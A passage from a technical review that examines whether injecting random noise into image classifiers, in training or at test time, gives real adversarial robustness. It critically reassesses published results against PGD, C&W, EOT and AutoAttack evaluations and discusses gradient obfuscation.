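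*A Novel Noise Injection-based Training Scheme for Better Model Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The noise levels are learned during training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found much better adversarial robustness and slightly better clean accuracy than with conventional gradient-based training. But their method also uses the noise to estimate the gradients, so the comparison changes both the noise and the training rule.

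An attacker who knows σ can also use the closed-form loss against networks that keep their noise on at test time, computing the gradient of the noise-aware loss directly instead of averaging over many draws as EOT does. Arous and colleagues tried a single FGSM step of this kind on MNIST networks with noise of σ = 0.6 or 0.8 in the first layer. At 0.6, the random network was almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one.

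### Keeping track of correlations

The closed form treats the noise in different units as independent, but one noisy unit feeds many units in the next layer, so their noise is correlated. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, measured the effect in a five-layer network trained on a small dataset of flower measurements. With input noise of σ = 0.1, a calculation without correlations put the standard deviation of the outputs at 1% to 2% of its true value. A calculation with correlations was accurate to within 1%.

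Petersen and colleagues start the noise at the input rather than in a hidden layer. They approximate the network as linear around each image, which gives the logits a covariance matrix of σ²·J_0·J_0ᵀ, where J_0 is the sensitivity of the logits to the image. Their loss again uses the probability that the correct logit beats each rival, now with the correlations included. Let g be the gap between the two logits and ∇g its gradient with respect to the pixels. The noise gives g a standard deviation of σ‖∇g‖, so the probability is

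P = Φ( g / (σ‖∇g‖) ) = Φ(d/σ)

where d = g/‖∇g‖ is the L2 distance to the boundary between the two classes if the network is locally linear. This is the flat-boundary formula turned into a training objective. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes g and ∇g equally and gains nothing. To raise P, the network has to move the boundary away from the image.

On MNIST, a small convolutional network trained this way kept 85% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 14% for the same architecture trained with ordinary cross-entropy. That budget is only about a fifth of the usual 0.3 for MNIST, and Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gives more robustness. Their CIFAR-10 tests, at budgets of 3/255 and 4/255, did not include the version that did best on MNIST.

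Petersen and colleagues tested their networks with a more careful attack than most. They ran PGD on both the training loss and cross-entropy and reported the more damaging result for their networks. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for any pixel, so that vanishing gradients would not be mistaken for robustness. This rule may also have lowered the cross-entropy network's measured accuracy, since very confident networks often have gradients that round to zero, and it could explain part of the gap between 14% and 85%.

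Without correlations, robustness to PGD appeared only at rather large σ. This makes sense if the calculation loses most of the noise on the way to the logits and so needs a larger σ to have any effect. But the same networks resisted *random* noise only when σ was rather small. Robustness to PGD and robustness to random noise should usually improve together, so the mismatch is a reason for caution about this simpler version, which is also closer to Arous and colleagues' method.

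Petersen and colleagues also introduced the noise at different depths of a five-layer network. The σ that gave the best accuracy was larger when the noise passed through more layers. A noise level that works well at one layer may therefore work poorly at another in the same network.

With the full calculation, one epoch of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 251 seconds, about 25 times as long as the 9.85 seconds for ordinary training. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Drawing random noise adds almost no computation, but it gives the optimiser much less accurate information about the distance to the boundary.

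### Random noise as a control

In a larger experiment, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*) used random hidden-layer noise only for comparison. They studied latent adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation of the hidden activations that raises the loss most and trains the network to withstand it. To test how much the direction of the perturbation matters, they also trained networks with random perturbations of the same length.

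Their image classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet. They first planted trojans in it, hidden triggers that produce a chosen wrong answer, and then fine-tuned it on clean images for one epoch. During that epoch they added either adversarial perturbations to the pixels, adversarial perturbations to the activations after the last residual block, or random noise to those same activations. They repeated each method with several perturbation sizes and tested the networks on 18 kinds of attack not used in training, which did not include PGD or FGSM.

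For every network trained with random perturbations, at least one network trained with latent adversarial training matched or beat it on both clean and robust accuracy. Most checkpoints from adversarial training on the pixels were less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than the network had been before the final epoch.

The contrast was weaker for text. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and perturbed layer 3. They tested it on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. Latent adversarial training gave the best results where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but it did not always beat random perturbations.

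These results do not establish whether random noise is better than no noise. The graphs show changes relative to the network before the final round of fine-tuning, and the paper describes no network that went through that round without perturbations. Fine-tuning on clean data could itself raise or lower robustness. The paper also does not explicitly state that the noise is off during testing, but the design implies it, because the perturbations are part of training and the test attacks change only the input.

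Matching the lengths also puts random noise at a disadvantage. With standard ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 activations after its last residual block. A random perturbation typically moves them along any one direction by about 1/317 of its length, while an adversarial one can put its whole length into the most harmful direction. The next operation averages over the 49 positions, which cancels most of the independent noise. Adding noise so late in the network also leaves nearly all the layers below it unconstrained. The experiment shows that direction matters greatly at equal length, but a test of what random noise can do would have to choose its size and layer separately.

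### Noise on the pixels alone

Experiments with Gaussian augmentation and similar pixel noise have clearer baselines. In a control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random pixel noise hardly changed the error rate of almost 90% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

The slightly better of the two kinds of noise randomly added or subtracted exactly 0.25 at each pixel. An FGSM attack could in principle have produced any of the resulting images, apart from pixels with no gradient. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of signs, and random sampling almost never finds the harmful ones. The confidence of the noise-trained networks in their wrong answers was also just as high, averaging above 97%.

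Ten years later, Wang, Wu and colleagues varied the noise more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations* (2024). They trained LeNet-5 and an adapted AlexNet on MNIST at 24 noise levels, with L2 lengths from 0.5 to 12. Over 784 pixels, these lengths correspond to σ between about 0.02 and 0.43. Each training set consisted of the 60,000 clean images and 20,000 noisy ones.

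Accuracy under FGSM, averaged over 24 attack sizes, never exceeded 40% for either architecture. It rose with the noise level, clearly for AlexNet and less reliably for LeNet-5, but averaged only about 30%. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on partly mislabelled images had about the same average accuracy. Training on FGSM examples gave more than 80% accuracy over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

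By contrast, AlexNet's accuracy on test images with random noise rose from below 90% to nearly 100%, and its clean accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. Wang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, and LeNet-5 sometimes failed to fit its training data at all as a result. Its uneven clean accuracy is therefore partly due to tuning. Their averages also combine results for very small and very large attacks, which could hide a gain against only the small ones.

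Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, provide the best evidence on how pixel noise performs against an iterative attack. They trained MNIST networks with Gaussian augmentation and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at the usual budget of 0.3, once using cross-entropy and once using the margin loss, which measures how far the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies, for noise alone and for noise with mild label smoothing.

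| Pixel noise σ | Clean, noise alone | PGD, noise alone | Clean, noise and smoothing | PGD, noise and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| 0.3 | 99.42% | 1.06% | 99.40% | 70.97% |
| 0.5 | 99.23% | 11.75% | 99.20% | 76.81% |
| 0.7 | 99.08% | 13.68% | 99.04% | 66.34% |
| 1.0 | 98.17% | 1.85% | – | – |

Noise alone provides little defence here, and none beyond σ = 0.7. The size of the noise doesn't explain this, because at σ = 0.5 a noisy image lies about 14 from the original in L2 distance, while an attack with a budget of 0.3 can move it by at most 8.4. Adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network were much less effective, and at σ = 0.5 the network trained with noise still classified 89.7% of them correctly. Testing only with these examples would have made noise look like an excellent defence.

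### Why label smoothing makes such a difference

Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, 100% for the correct class and 0% for the rest, with a less confident one. With smoothing parameter α and N classes, the target is 1 − α + α/N for the correct class and α/N for every other class. The results in the table are for α = 0.2, which makes the targets 82% and 2%. Shafahi and colleagues also tried α = 0.95, which makes them 14.5% and 9.5%, so a network that matches these targets ranks the correct class only slightly above the others.

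To explain the effect, they approximate the network as linear and estimate the smallest L∞ change that turns class y into class i:

ε = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖₁

Here z_y and z_i are the two logits, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values over all pixels. Robustness can come from a larger gap between the logits or from a smaller difference between their gradients. Shafahi and colleagues measured both in MNIST networks. Noise alone mostly widened the gap and only slightly reduced the gradient difference. Label smoothing alone shrank both, which slightly reduced robustness overall. Combining noise with label smoothing sharply reduced the gradient difference.

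The hidden penalty from noise helps explain this. Smoothed labels prevent the network from lowering that penalty by becoming more confident instead of making its logits flatter. With targets of 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each other class, the ideal gap between the correct logit and any other is 0.42, and the penalty's weight for the correct class stays at 0.12 instead of falling towards zero. The noise therefore continues to push the network towards nearly constant logits around each training image. Smoothing without noise encourages small gaps only at the training images themselves, so the logits can still change sharply nearby.

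Logit squeezing similarly adds a penalty on the size of the logits, equal to β times the square root of the sum of their squares over a batch. On MNIST, with noise of σ = 0.5 and β = 2, it gave 99.21% accuracy on clean images and 78.36% under PGD. With the same penalty and no noise, clean accuracy fell to 64.14% and accuracy under PGD fell to 0%.

Researchers continue to pair noise with an additional loss. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2026) observe that naive noise injection often lowers clean accuracy. They add one loss that packs each class tightly together in the last hidden layer and widens the margins between classes, and another that draws the activations of noisy images towards those of clean ones. They also link stable activations under Gaussian noise to lower curvature of the loss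 around the input. They address noisy inputs rather than adversarial attacks, so their work is mainly relevant to preserving clean accuracy.

### The same gains under longer attacks

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues seemed to have found a replacement for adversarial training that needed less computation. They trained a large network, a Wide-ResNet, with logit squeezing (β = 10) and pixel noise of σ = 30 on the 0–255 scale (about 0.12 on a 0–1 scale). Its accuracy was 90.49% on clean images and 49.73% under 20 steps of PGD on the margin loss, at the standard budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.25% and 46.90%.

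More steps removed the advantage:

| PGD steps | Accuracy with squeezing and noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues accept that their network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. It does keep some robustness, since an undefended CIFAR-10 network would have almost no accuracy left at this budget. But 40.94% is an upper limit from a single type of attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The paper's CIFAR-10 results also include no network trained with noise alone, so we cannot tell from them how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the noise.

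Other networks in the paper show that measured robustness can depend heavily on the attacker's loss. One with strong label smoothing and σ = 40 kept 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, but only 19.27% under the same attack on the margin loss. This gap means that the cross-entropy gradient was a poor guide to the nearest error, which is the symptom of gradient obfuscation. The network's clean accuracy, 86.12%, did not reveal the problem.

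Shafahi and colleagues defend their method by noting that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget, and that plots of the loss around eight images look smooth. These checks would detect an attack that fails completely, but they don't rule out one that only needs more steps or a different loss. The paper's own figures suggest this milder failure.

The results on CIFAR-100 are somewhat better for noise. The accuracy of a squeezed network with σ = 20 fell from 37.08% under seven PGD steps to 26.00% under 200, while that of an adversarially trained network fell from 20.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network also had slightly higher clean accuracy. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, trained on examples from only two PGD steps, and the attacks reported for this dataset all use cross-entropy.

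These findings also make the hidden-layer experiment harder to interpret. Arous and colleagues' squared error holds the logits near fixed targets, much as label smoothing and logit squeezing do, so their networks combine noise with the kind of constraint that made pixel noise look strongest under short attacks. Their PGD curves may reflect flatter networks, a harder search for the attacker, or both. Attacking the same networks with the margin loss and many more steps, and comparing them with a control trained with squared error and almost no noise, would separate these explanations.

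## Noise kept on at test time under white-box attack

Many researchers leave the noise on at test time and report much higher robust accuracy than anyone has found with training-only noise. Their figures are harder to interpret because the noise can also disrupt the gradients that the attacker relies on.

### Random Self-Ensemble

The best-known early design is Random Self-Ensemble, which some later papers call RobustNet. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) put a noise layer before every convolution and trained the network with fresh noise at each step. To classify an image, the network processes it several times with different noise, averages the class probabilities and picks the most probable class.

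Training uses one noise draw at a time, but it also lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. If p is the probability that a noisy network assigns to the correct class, training lowers the average of −log p. By Jensen's inequality, this average is never smaller than −log of the average p, which is the loss of the averaged prediction. For example, if two draws give p = 0.9 and p = 0.5, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the averaged prediction, 0.7, is 0.36.

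Liu and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNeXt, on CIFAR-10, and a smaller network on STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they usually set the noise level σ to 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others, but for ResNeXt they used 0.1 throughout. They averaged 50 predictions, although accuracy hardly improved beyond ten.

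They attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a small harmful change instead of using up a fixed budget. It minimises

c·g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where g measures how far the correct logit still leads and ‖x′ − x‖ is the L2 length of the change. A larger c makes the attack care more about causing an error and less about keeping the change small. The attacker knew about the noise, and Liu and colleagues adapted the objective accordingly. The table gives accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at five values of c.

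| Defence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.38% | 8.93% | 5.06% | 3.56% | 2.19% |
| Pixel noise in training, capped ReLU | 75.06% | 47.93% | 30.94% | 20.69% | 13.50% |
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.00% | 86.06% | 79.44% | 67.19% | 34.75% |

The same c can produce changes of different lengths on different networks, so the columns do not correspond to perturbation budgets. An average L2 change of 0.21 fooled the undefended network on more than 99% of images, but the defended one on only about 20%. In the paper's comparison, adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than Random Self-Ensemble but took about ten times as long.

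More noise helped against strong attacks and lowered accuracy under weak ones. Averaging fifty predictions was about eight percentage points more accurate than using a single one when c was below 0.4, but less accurate once c exceeded 1. If an adversarial image fools the network on 70% of noise draws, a single prediction is still right 30% of the time, but the average of fifty is almost always wrong.

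Liu and colleagues also tested training noise and test noise separately. VGG-16 with noise added only at test time classified about 20% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. With noise only during training, accuracy under weaker attacks was lower than with noise in both phases, and they concluded that averaging noisy predictions at test time is crucial. But switching the noise off at test time also gives the attacker exact gradients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better predictions from that of a harder search for adversarial examples.

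Their theoretical argument is that the noise penalises the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. The argument starts from the trace penalty, (σ²/2)·tr(∇²L), and assumes that the loss is convex. However, the Hessian, ∇²L, measures how quickly the slope changes, not the slope itself, so the argument doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant.

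### How noise hides the gradient, and how averaging recovers it

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences include operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Random defences change the gradient on every draw. Nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them depended on at least one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

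Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness by averaging. Let g(η) be the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel when the noise is η. The order of differentiating and averaging does not matter, so

∇E[L] = E[∇L]

and the average of g(η), written ḡ, is the derivative of the average loss. The attacker wants ḡ but observes ḡ plus an error with mean zero and variance V. Averaging K independent draws gives the estimate

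ĝ = (1/K)·(g(η₁) + … + g(η_K))

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of K errors, each with variance V, has variance K·V. Dividing the sum by K gives the average and divides the variance by K², leaving V/K. The typical error of the average is therefore √(V/K), and halving it takes four times as many draws.

PGD in the L-infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker needs enough draws to get most of the signs right. Suppose the loss has an average derivative of 0.1 with respect to every pixel, and the noise adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each draw, so V = 0.25. The average of K draws has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.1/√(V/K)). Each wrong sign cancels the effect of a correct one, so if a share p of the signs are correct, a step has 2p − 1 of the effect of a perfect step.

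| Draws per step | Typical error | Correct signs | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 74% | 47% |
| 68 | 0.06 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% |

With 68 noise draws per step, a 40-step attack needs 2,720 gradients per image. This is slow but feasible, and Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack does not make a network more robust.

An attack with one draw per step also partly averages out the noise, because it draws new noise at each step. In the example, each step moves a pixel in the harmful direction by an average of 0.16 of a full step. Over 40 steps, this would add up to about six full steps if the pixel did not reach the edge of the budget first. Long attacks may therefore gain less from EOT than the table suggests.

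Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If the average loss is almost flat around an image, as it was for Croce and Hein's network with very large logits, its gradient ḡ is close to zero and extra draws do not help. An attacker may also be able to avoid sampling, as Arous and colleagues did with their closed-form loss.

### An independent retest

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared Random Self-Ensemble with other defences based on noise or compression. The comparison used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with further tests on SVHN and ImageNet.

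On VGG-16, they varied where the noise went and attacked each version with C&W:

| Version | σ before the first convolution | σ before the others | Combined σ by a rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Inner layers only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| First layer only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| First layer only, stronger | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |

Noise in all layers gave the highest robustness. The last column sums the noise variances over VGG-16's 13 convolutions, assuming each layer passes noise on at unchanged strength. By this estimate, the version with noise in all layers also had the most total noise, so its advantage may not come from placement alone. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave ResNet-20 the same robustness.

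Dziedzic and Krishnan also concluded that a network must train with strong noise to tolerate it. They tested this in detail by adding noise to the *weights* instead of the activations. With σ = 0.01, clean accuracy hardly fell and robustness did not improve. With σ = 0.02 added only at test time, the network did no better than guessing. Training the network with this noise restored its clean accuracy, and raising σ to 0.07 then made it more robust but less accurate on clean images.

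They put the threshold at roughly the standard deviation of the values being perturbed. In their networks, activations had a standard deviation about ten times that of the weights, so by this rule the threshold for activation noise would be nearer 0.2 than 0.02. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 could not tolerate noise of 0.2 and 0.1 added only at test time. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found activation noise much more effective than weight noise, partly because the larger activations can tolerate more of it. When the noise scale was learned during training, it usually shrank so far that the network became much less robust.

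Researchers tested for gradient obfuscation by attacking a ResNet-20 that had noise in every layer and a clean accuracy of 88%. Averaging the gradient over ten noise draws at each of PGD's 40 steps, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points more than ordinary PGD did. Using more than ten draws made little further difference. They concluded that the noise partly hides the gradient and that EOT only partly recovers it.

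Accuracy may also level off because ten draws already give the attacker a good estimate of the average gradient, so more draws add little. The remaining accuracy may then reflect weights that are harder to attack, or a loss surface that misleads gradient attacks even without randomness. More EOT draws cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, but a different loss, many restarts or a gradient-free attack might.

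Dziedzic and Krishnan also tried the decision-based Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves towards the original while trying to stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary. With the noise on, the boundary shifts on every query. Only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the attack's main stage began. The attack still failed after the search was repeated until every image had a valid start and the attack was run for 25,000 iterations. Trying each direction several times would have helped, but would have taken several times as many queries. The attack's failure therefore provides little evidence about the robustness of the weights themselves.

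### Why small adversarial changes do not survive noise

The C&W attack can make a network with test-time noise look more robust than it is, because the attack often stops just past the decision boundary. If an adversarial image lies a distance a past the boundary, the flat-boundary formula gives a probability of Φ(−a/σ) that noise moves it back across. The network therefore classifies the image correctly on 46% of noise draws at a = 0.1σ, but on only 2.3% at a = 2σ. An attacker who knows about the noise can move the image a little further past the boundary to make it reliably adversarial.

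Dziedzic and Krishnan saw this effect when they added noise to the pixels of attacked images and gave them to ordinary networks. The attacks, which did not account for the noise, had reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. Compressing the images worked about as well, so randomness was not essential. As the adversarial changes grew, the range of noise levels that restored the correct answer narrowed and finally disappeared.

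An attack that accounted for noise did much better, even when designed for the wrong kind. One adaptive step designed for Laplace noise reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network defended with Gaussian pixel noise to 23.8%. With unlimited steps, Dziedzic and Krishnan could reduce the accuracy of such defences to zero. They also found that the network's output curved more sharply at adversarial images, where the largest Hessian eigenvalues were about ten times higher than at the originals. This is another sign that predictions on adversarial images are unstable.

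The adversarially trained network was more robust under PGD, while the network with noise in every layer was more robust under C&W. At c = 0.4, C&W needed an average L2 change of 0.63 to fool the noisy network and 0.57 to fool the adversarially trained one. The attack accounted for the noise in the tests by Dziedzic and Krishnan and by Liu and colleagues, but part of the difference may still arise because it is hard to find an image that stays adversarial each time the noise is redrawn.

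### Noise without training

Adding noise to an already trained network did not protect it in a control experiment by Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), reported in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They added Gaussian noise to every set of activations in a ResNet-20 with 89.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with FGSM, a weak single-step attack, using averaged gradients. The noise gave no robustness at any σ they tried, and accuracy fell quickly as either the noise or the attack grew. Multiplicative noise did not help either.

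Dhillon and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and switched it off for testing. Dropout used this way is another kind of training-only noise, and the networks were no more robust than an ordinary one.

The paper's own defence, stochastic activation pruning, can also be applied to networks that are already trained. Each layer samples its activations at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. It then sets those never picked to zero and scales up the rest. The table gives the defence's accuracy under an iterative attack with an L-infinity budget of λ on the 0–255 pixel scale.

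| Network and source of the attack | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, own gradients | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned network, own gradients averaged over 10 draws | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned network, images made on the ordinary network | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

Adversarial images made on the ordinary network did more damage to the pruned network than images made with full knowledge of it. A white-box attacker could have used the more damaging images, so the middle row overstates the defence's robustness. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking the pruned network.

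Athalye and colleagues then reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 9% at a budget of 0.015, just under λ = 4, and to 0% at 0.031. Dhillon and colleagues' attack took only four steps at λ = 4, while Athalye and colleagues generally ran theirs for 100 to 10,000 and also fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Both groups averaged over ten draws, so the number of draws does not explain the difference in results. Even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as correct if any of ten predictions was right, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%.

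### Noisy codes and the information bottleneck

Another line of research adds noise to a single hidden layer in order to limit how much information passes through it. An information bottleneck turns the image X into a code Z that reveals as little as possible about X while still predicting the label Y. In symbols, training minimises

−I(Z, Y) + β·I(Z, X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression.

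*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) introduced a practical version. For every image, the network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each unit of the code and then draws the unit's value from that Gaussian. The loss is cross-entropy plus β times a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian. For one unit, the penalty is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This discourages the network from making its activations larger to reduce the effect of the noise. A unit with μ = 0 and s = 1 incurs no penalty. Raising μ to 3 adds a penalty of 4.5, and cutting s to 0.1 adds 1.8. The protection depends on β, and when β was very small, the networks learned to make s almost zero.

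On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% under C&W, while bottleneck networks were much more accurate over a broad range of β and kept a clean accuracy above 98.4%. The tests averaged over 12 noise draws, but removing the noise by setting s to zero made no noticeable difference. If the measured robustness was real, it therefore came from the weights, which would support using noise only during training.

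The ImageNet result was less convincing. The attack was meant to make the network label 30 photographs "soccer ball". It failed on 13 of them, whereas it always succeeded on networks without a bottleneck. But it changed the predicted class on all 30, so robust accuracy on these images was zero by the usual definition.

*Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Choi, 2019) treated every hidden layer as a bottleneck and also reported a gain in adversarial robustness, in its case on MNIST. The boldest results came from *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020). Its conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the last hidden layer during training and removes it for testing. It also pulls the activations of each image towards a learned average for its class.

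Fischer and Alemi trained large Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 with heavy data augmentation and no batch normalisation. Many of the networks with a conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, although they were not trained on adversarial examples. Their clean accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 94.4% for a network without the bottleneck. The result depended on leaving out batch normalisation, since CEB networks that used it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same attack.

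CEB penalises the distance between an activation and its class average, but not the distance between the class averages themselves. Training could therefore move the averages so far apart that noise with σ = 1 hardly mattered. This would also make the network's predictions very confident, which can weaken PGD.

### The bottleneck results under stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi, one of CEB's two authors, co-authored this re-evaluation.

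On MNIST, variational bottleneck networks again looked robust under FGSM. But some kept more than 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image plain grey and should reduce any network to guessing, so the attack was missing errors. Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.2 from many random starting points, and accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. At a budget of 0.1, enough restarts made the bottleneck networks less robust than the ordinary one. Switching off the noise at test time changed the bottleneck networks' results, unlike in the original experiments.

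For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 followed by three fully connected layers, a different architecture from Fischer and Alemi's. Under 20 steps of PGD, some of their undefended networks scored above 45.8%, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network. Since these networks had no real defence, the attack was too weak to support any comparison with adversarial training.

They therefore switched to a stronger set of attacks, which combined two self-adjusting PGD attacks from AutoAttack, each with 5 restarts and 100 steps, and one that targeted each of the other classes in turn, with 10 restarts and 200 steps. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed, and the best reached 15.8%. For comparison, Gonçalves and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 44.28% under full AutoAttack. Plots of the loss around test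 images showed large flat areas, which explains why PGD with cross-entropy made so little progress.

Some CEB networks were still significantly more robust than the undefended ones. Korshunova and colleagues could not explain the variation between seeds and called the overall evidence for a gain inconclusive. Since CEB trains with noise and then removes it, its best result of 15.8% suggests that training-only noise may give some protection at 8/255, but much less than the original experiments implied, and not reliably.

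A small artificial problem shows why compression doesn't always produce robustness. Each input has two features. The sign of the first always matches the label and is usually hard to reverse, because the feature's values range up to 10. The sign of the second matches the label only 90% of the time, and its values never exceed 1. An ideal bottleneck would pass on only the sign of the first feature, a single bit. The trained network used both features, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1.

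Later papers have also claimed robustness. *IB-RAR* (2023) uses mutual information between layers as a regulariser and reports gains with and without adversarial training. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) reports that a tighter version of the bottleneck objective significantly improves robustness. Such gains are convincing only if they hold under attacks that use restarts and attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits.

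### Learned noise in features and weights

*Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* (Wu and Han, 2025) reports the highest figures. Its method, DSGN, adds Gaussian noise to the activations of the last hidden layer and to the weights of the final classifier. It then scales both to length one, so each logit depends on the angle between the noisy activations and the noisy weights for that class.

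The noise levels are learned with a loss equal to cross-entropy minus the sum of ln σ over all the noise sources. The extra term rewards noise, because raising any σ lowers −ln σ, although by less and less as σ grows. Wu and Han instead describe it as preventing excessive noise. Some reward for noise is probably necessary, since noise scales usually shrank when they were learned in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments. Scaling to length one happens after the noise enters, so it doesn't stop the network from reducing the noise's relative effect by enlarging its activations.

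The published training algorithm uses only clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 92.21% accuracy on clean images and 80.43% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Wu and Han do not mention averaging over noise when describing the main attacks. In a separate test, they averaged the gradient over 80 noise draws, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 78.32%.

These numbers would be exceptionally high if they measured real robustness. The most robust network in Bunzel's survey is much larger and reaches only 75.28% under AutoAttack. DSGN adds its activation noise at the last hidden layer, where it does little to stop the earlier layers from amplifying an attack. Yet in Wu and Han's component tests, this noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from 2.3% to 75.2%.

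Their AutoAttack results give a more specific reason for doubt. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy more than PGD alone. The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, including those for three other published random defences (RPF, CTRW and RN).

| Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 52.16% | 47.69% | −4.47 |
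| Additive noise | 57.61% | 62.25% | +4.64 |
| Multiplicative noise | 59.49% | 63.78% | +4.29 |
| RPF | 61.27% | 64.38% | +3.11 |
| CTRW | 69.48% | 73.56% | +4.08 |
| RN | 74.55% | 67.07% | −7.48 |
| DSGN | 80.43% | 84.52% | +4.09 |

The deterministic network's accuracy dropped as expected, but accuracy rose for five of the six random networks. DSGN scored higher under AutoAttack than under single-step FGSM, where its accuracy was 82.32%. AutoAttack was evidently not working properly on most of the random networks.

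Results with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point just across the decision boundary, support the same conclusion. DeepFool reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.35% but left DSGN's at 88.43%. However, fresh noise tends to push images that barely cross a boundary back over it, so this result is weak evidence that the boundary has moved.

Wu and Han present evidence against obfuscation. PGD did more damage than FGSM, accuracy fell as the budget grew, and it approached zero when the budget was unlimited. With 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was still 80.0%. As with Shafahi and colleagues' checks, an attack that is only partly effective would pass these tests. The test with 80 draws is their best evidence because it directly addresses the randomness, but it does not address a misleading average loss. A useful further test would be to make adversarial images with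 the noise switched off, using several losses and many restarts, and try them on the noisy network. If they fooled it much more often than PGD did, most of the reported 80% would be due to PGD failing to find adversarial images that exist.

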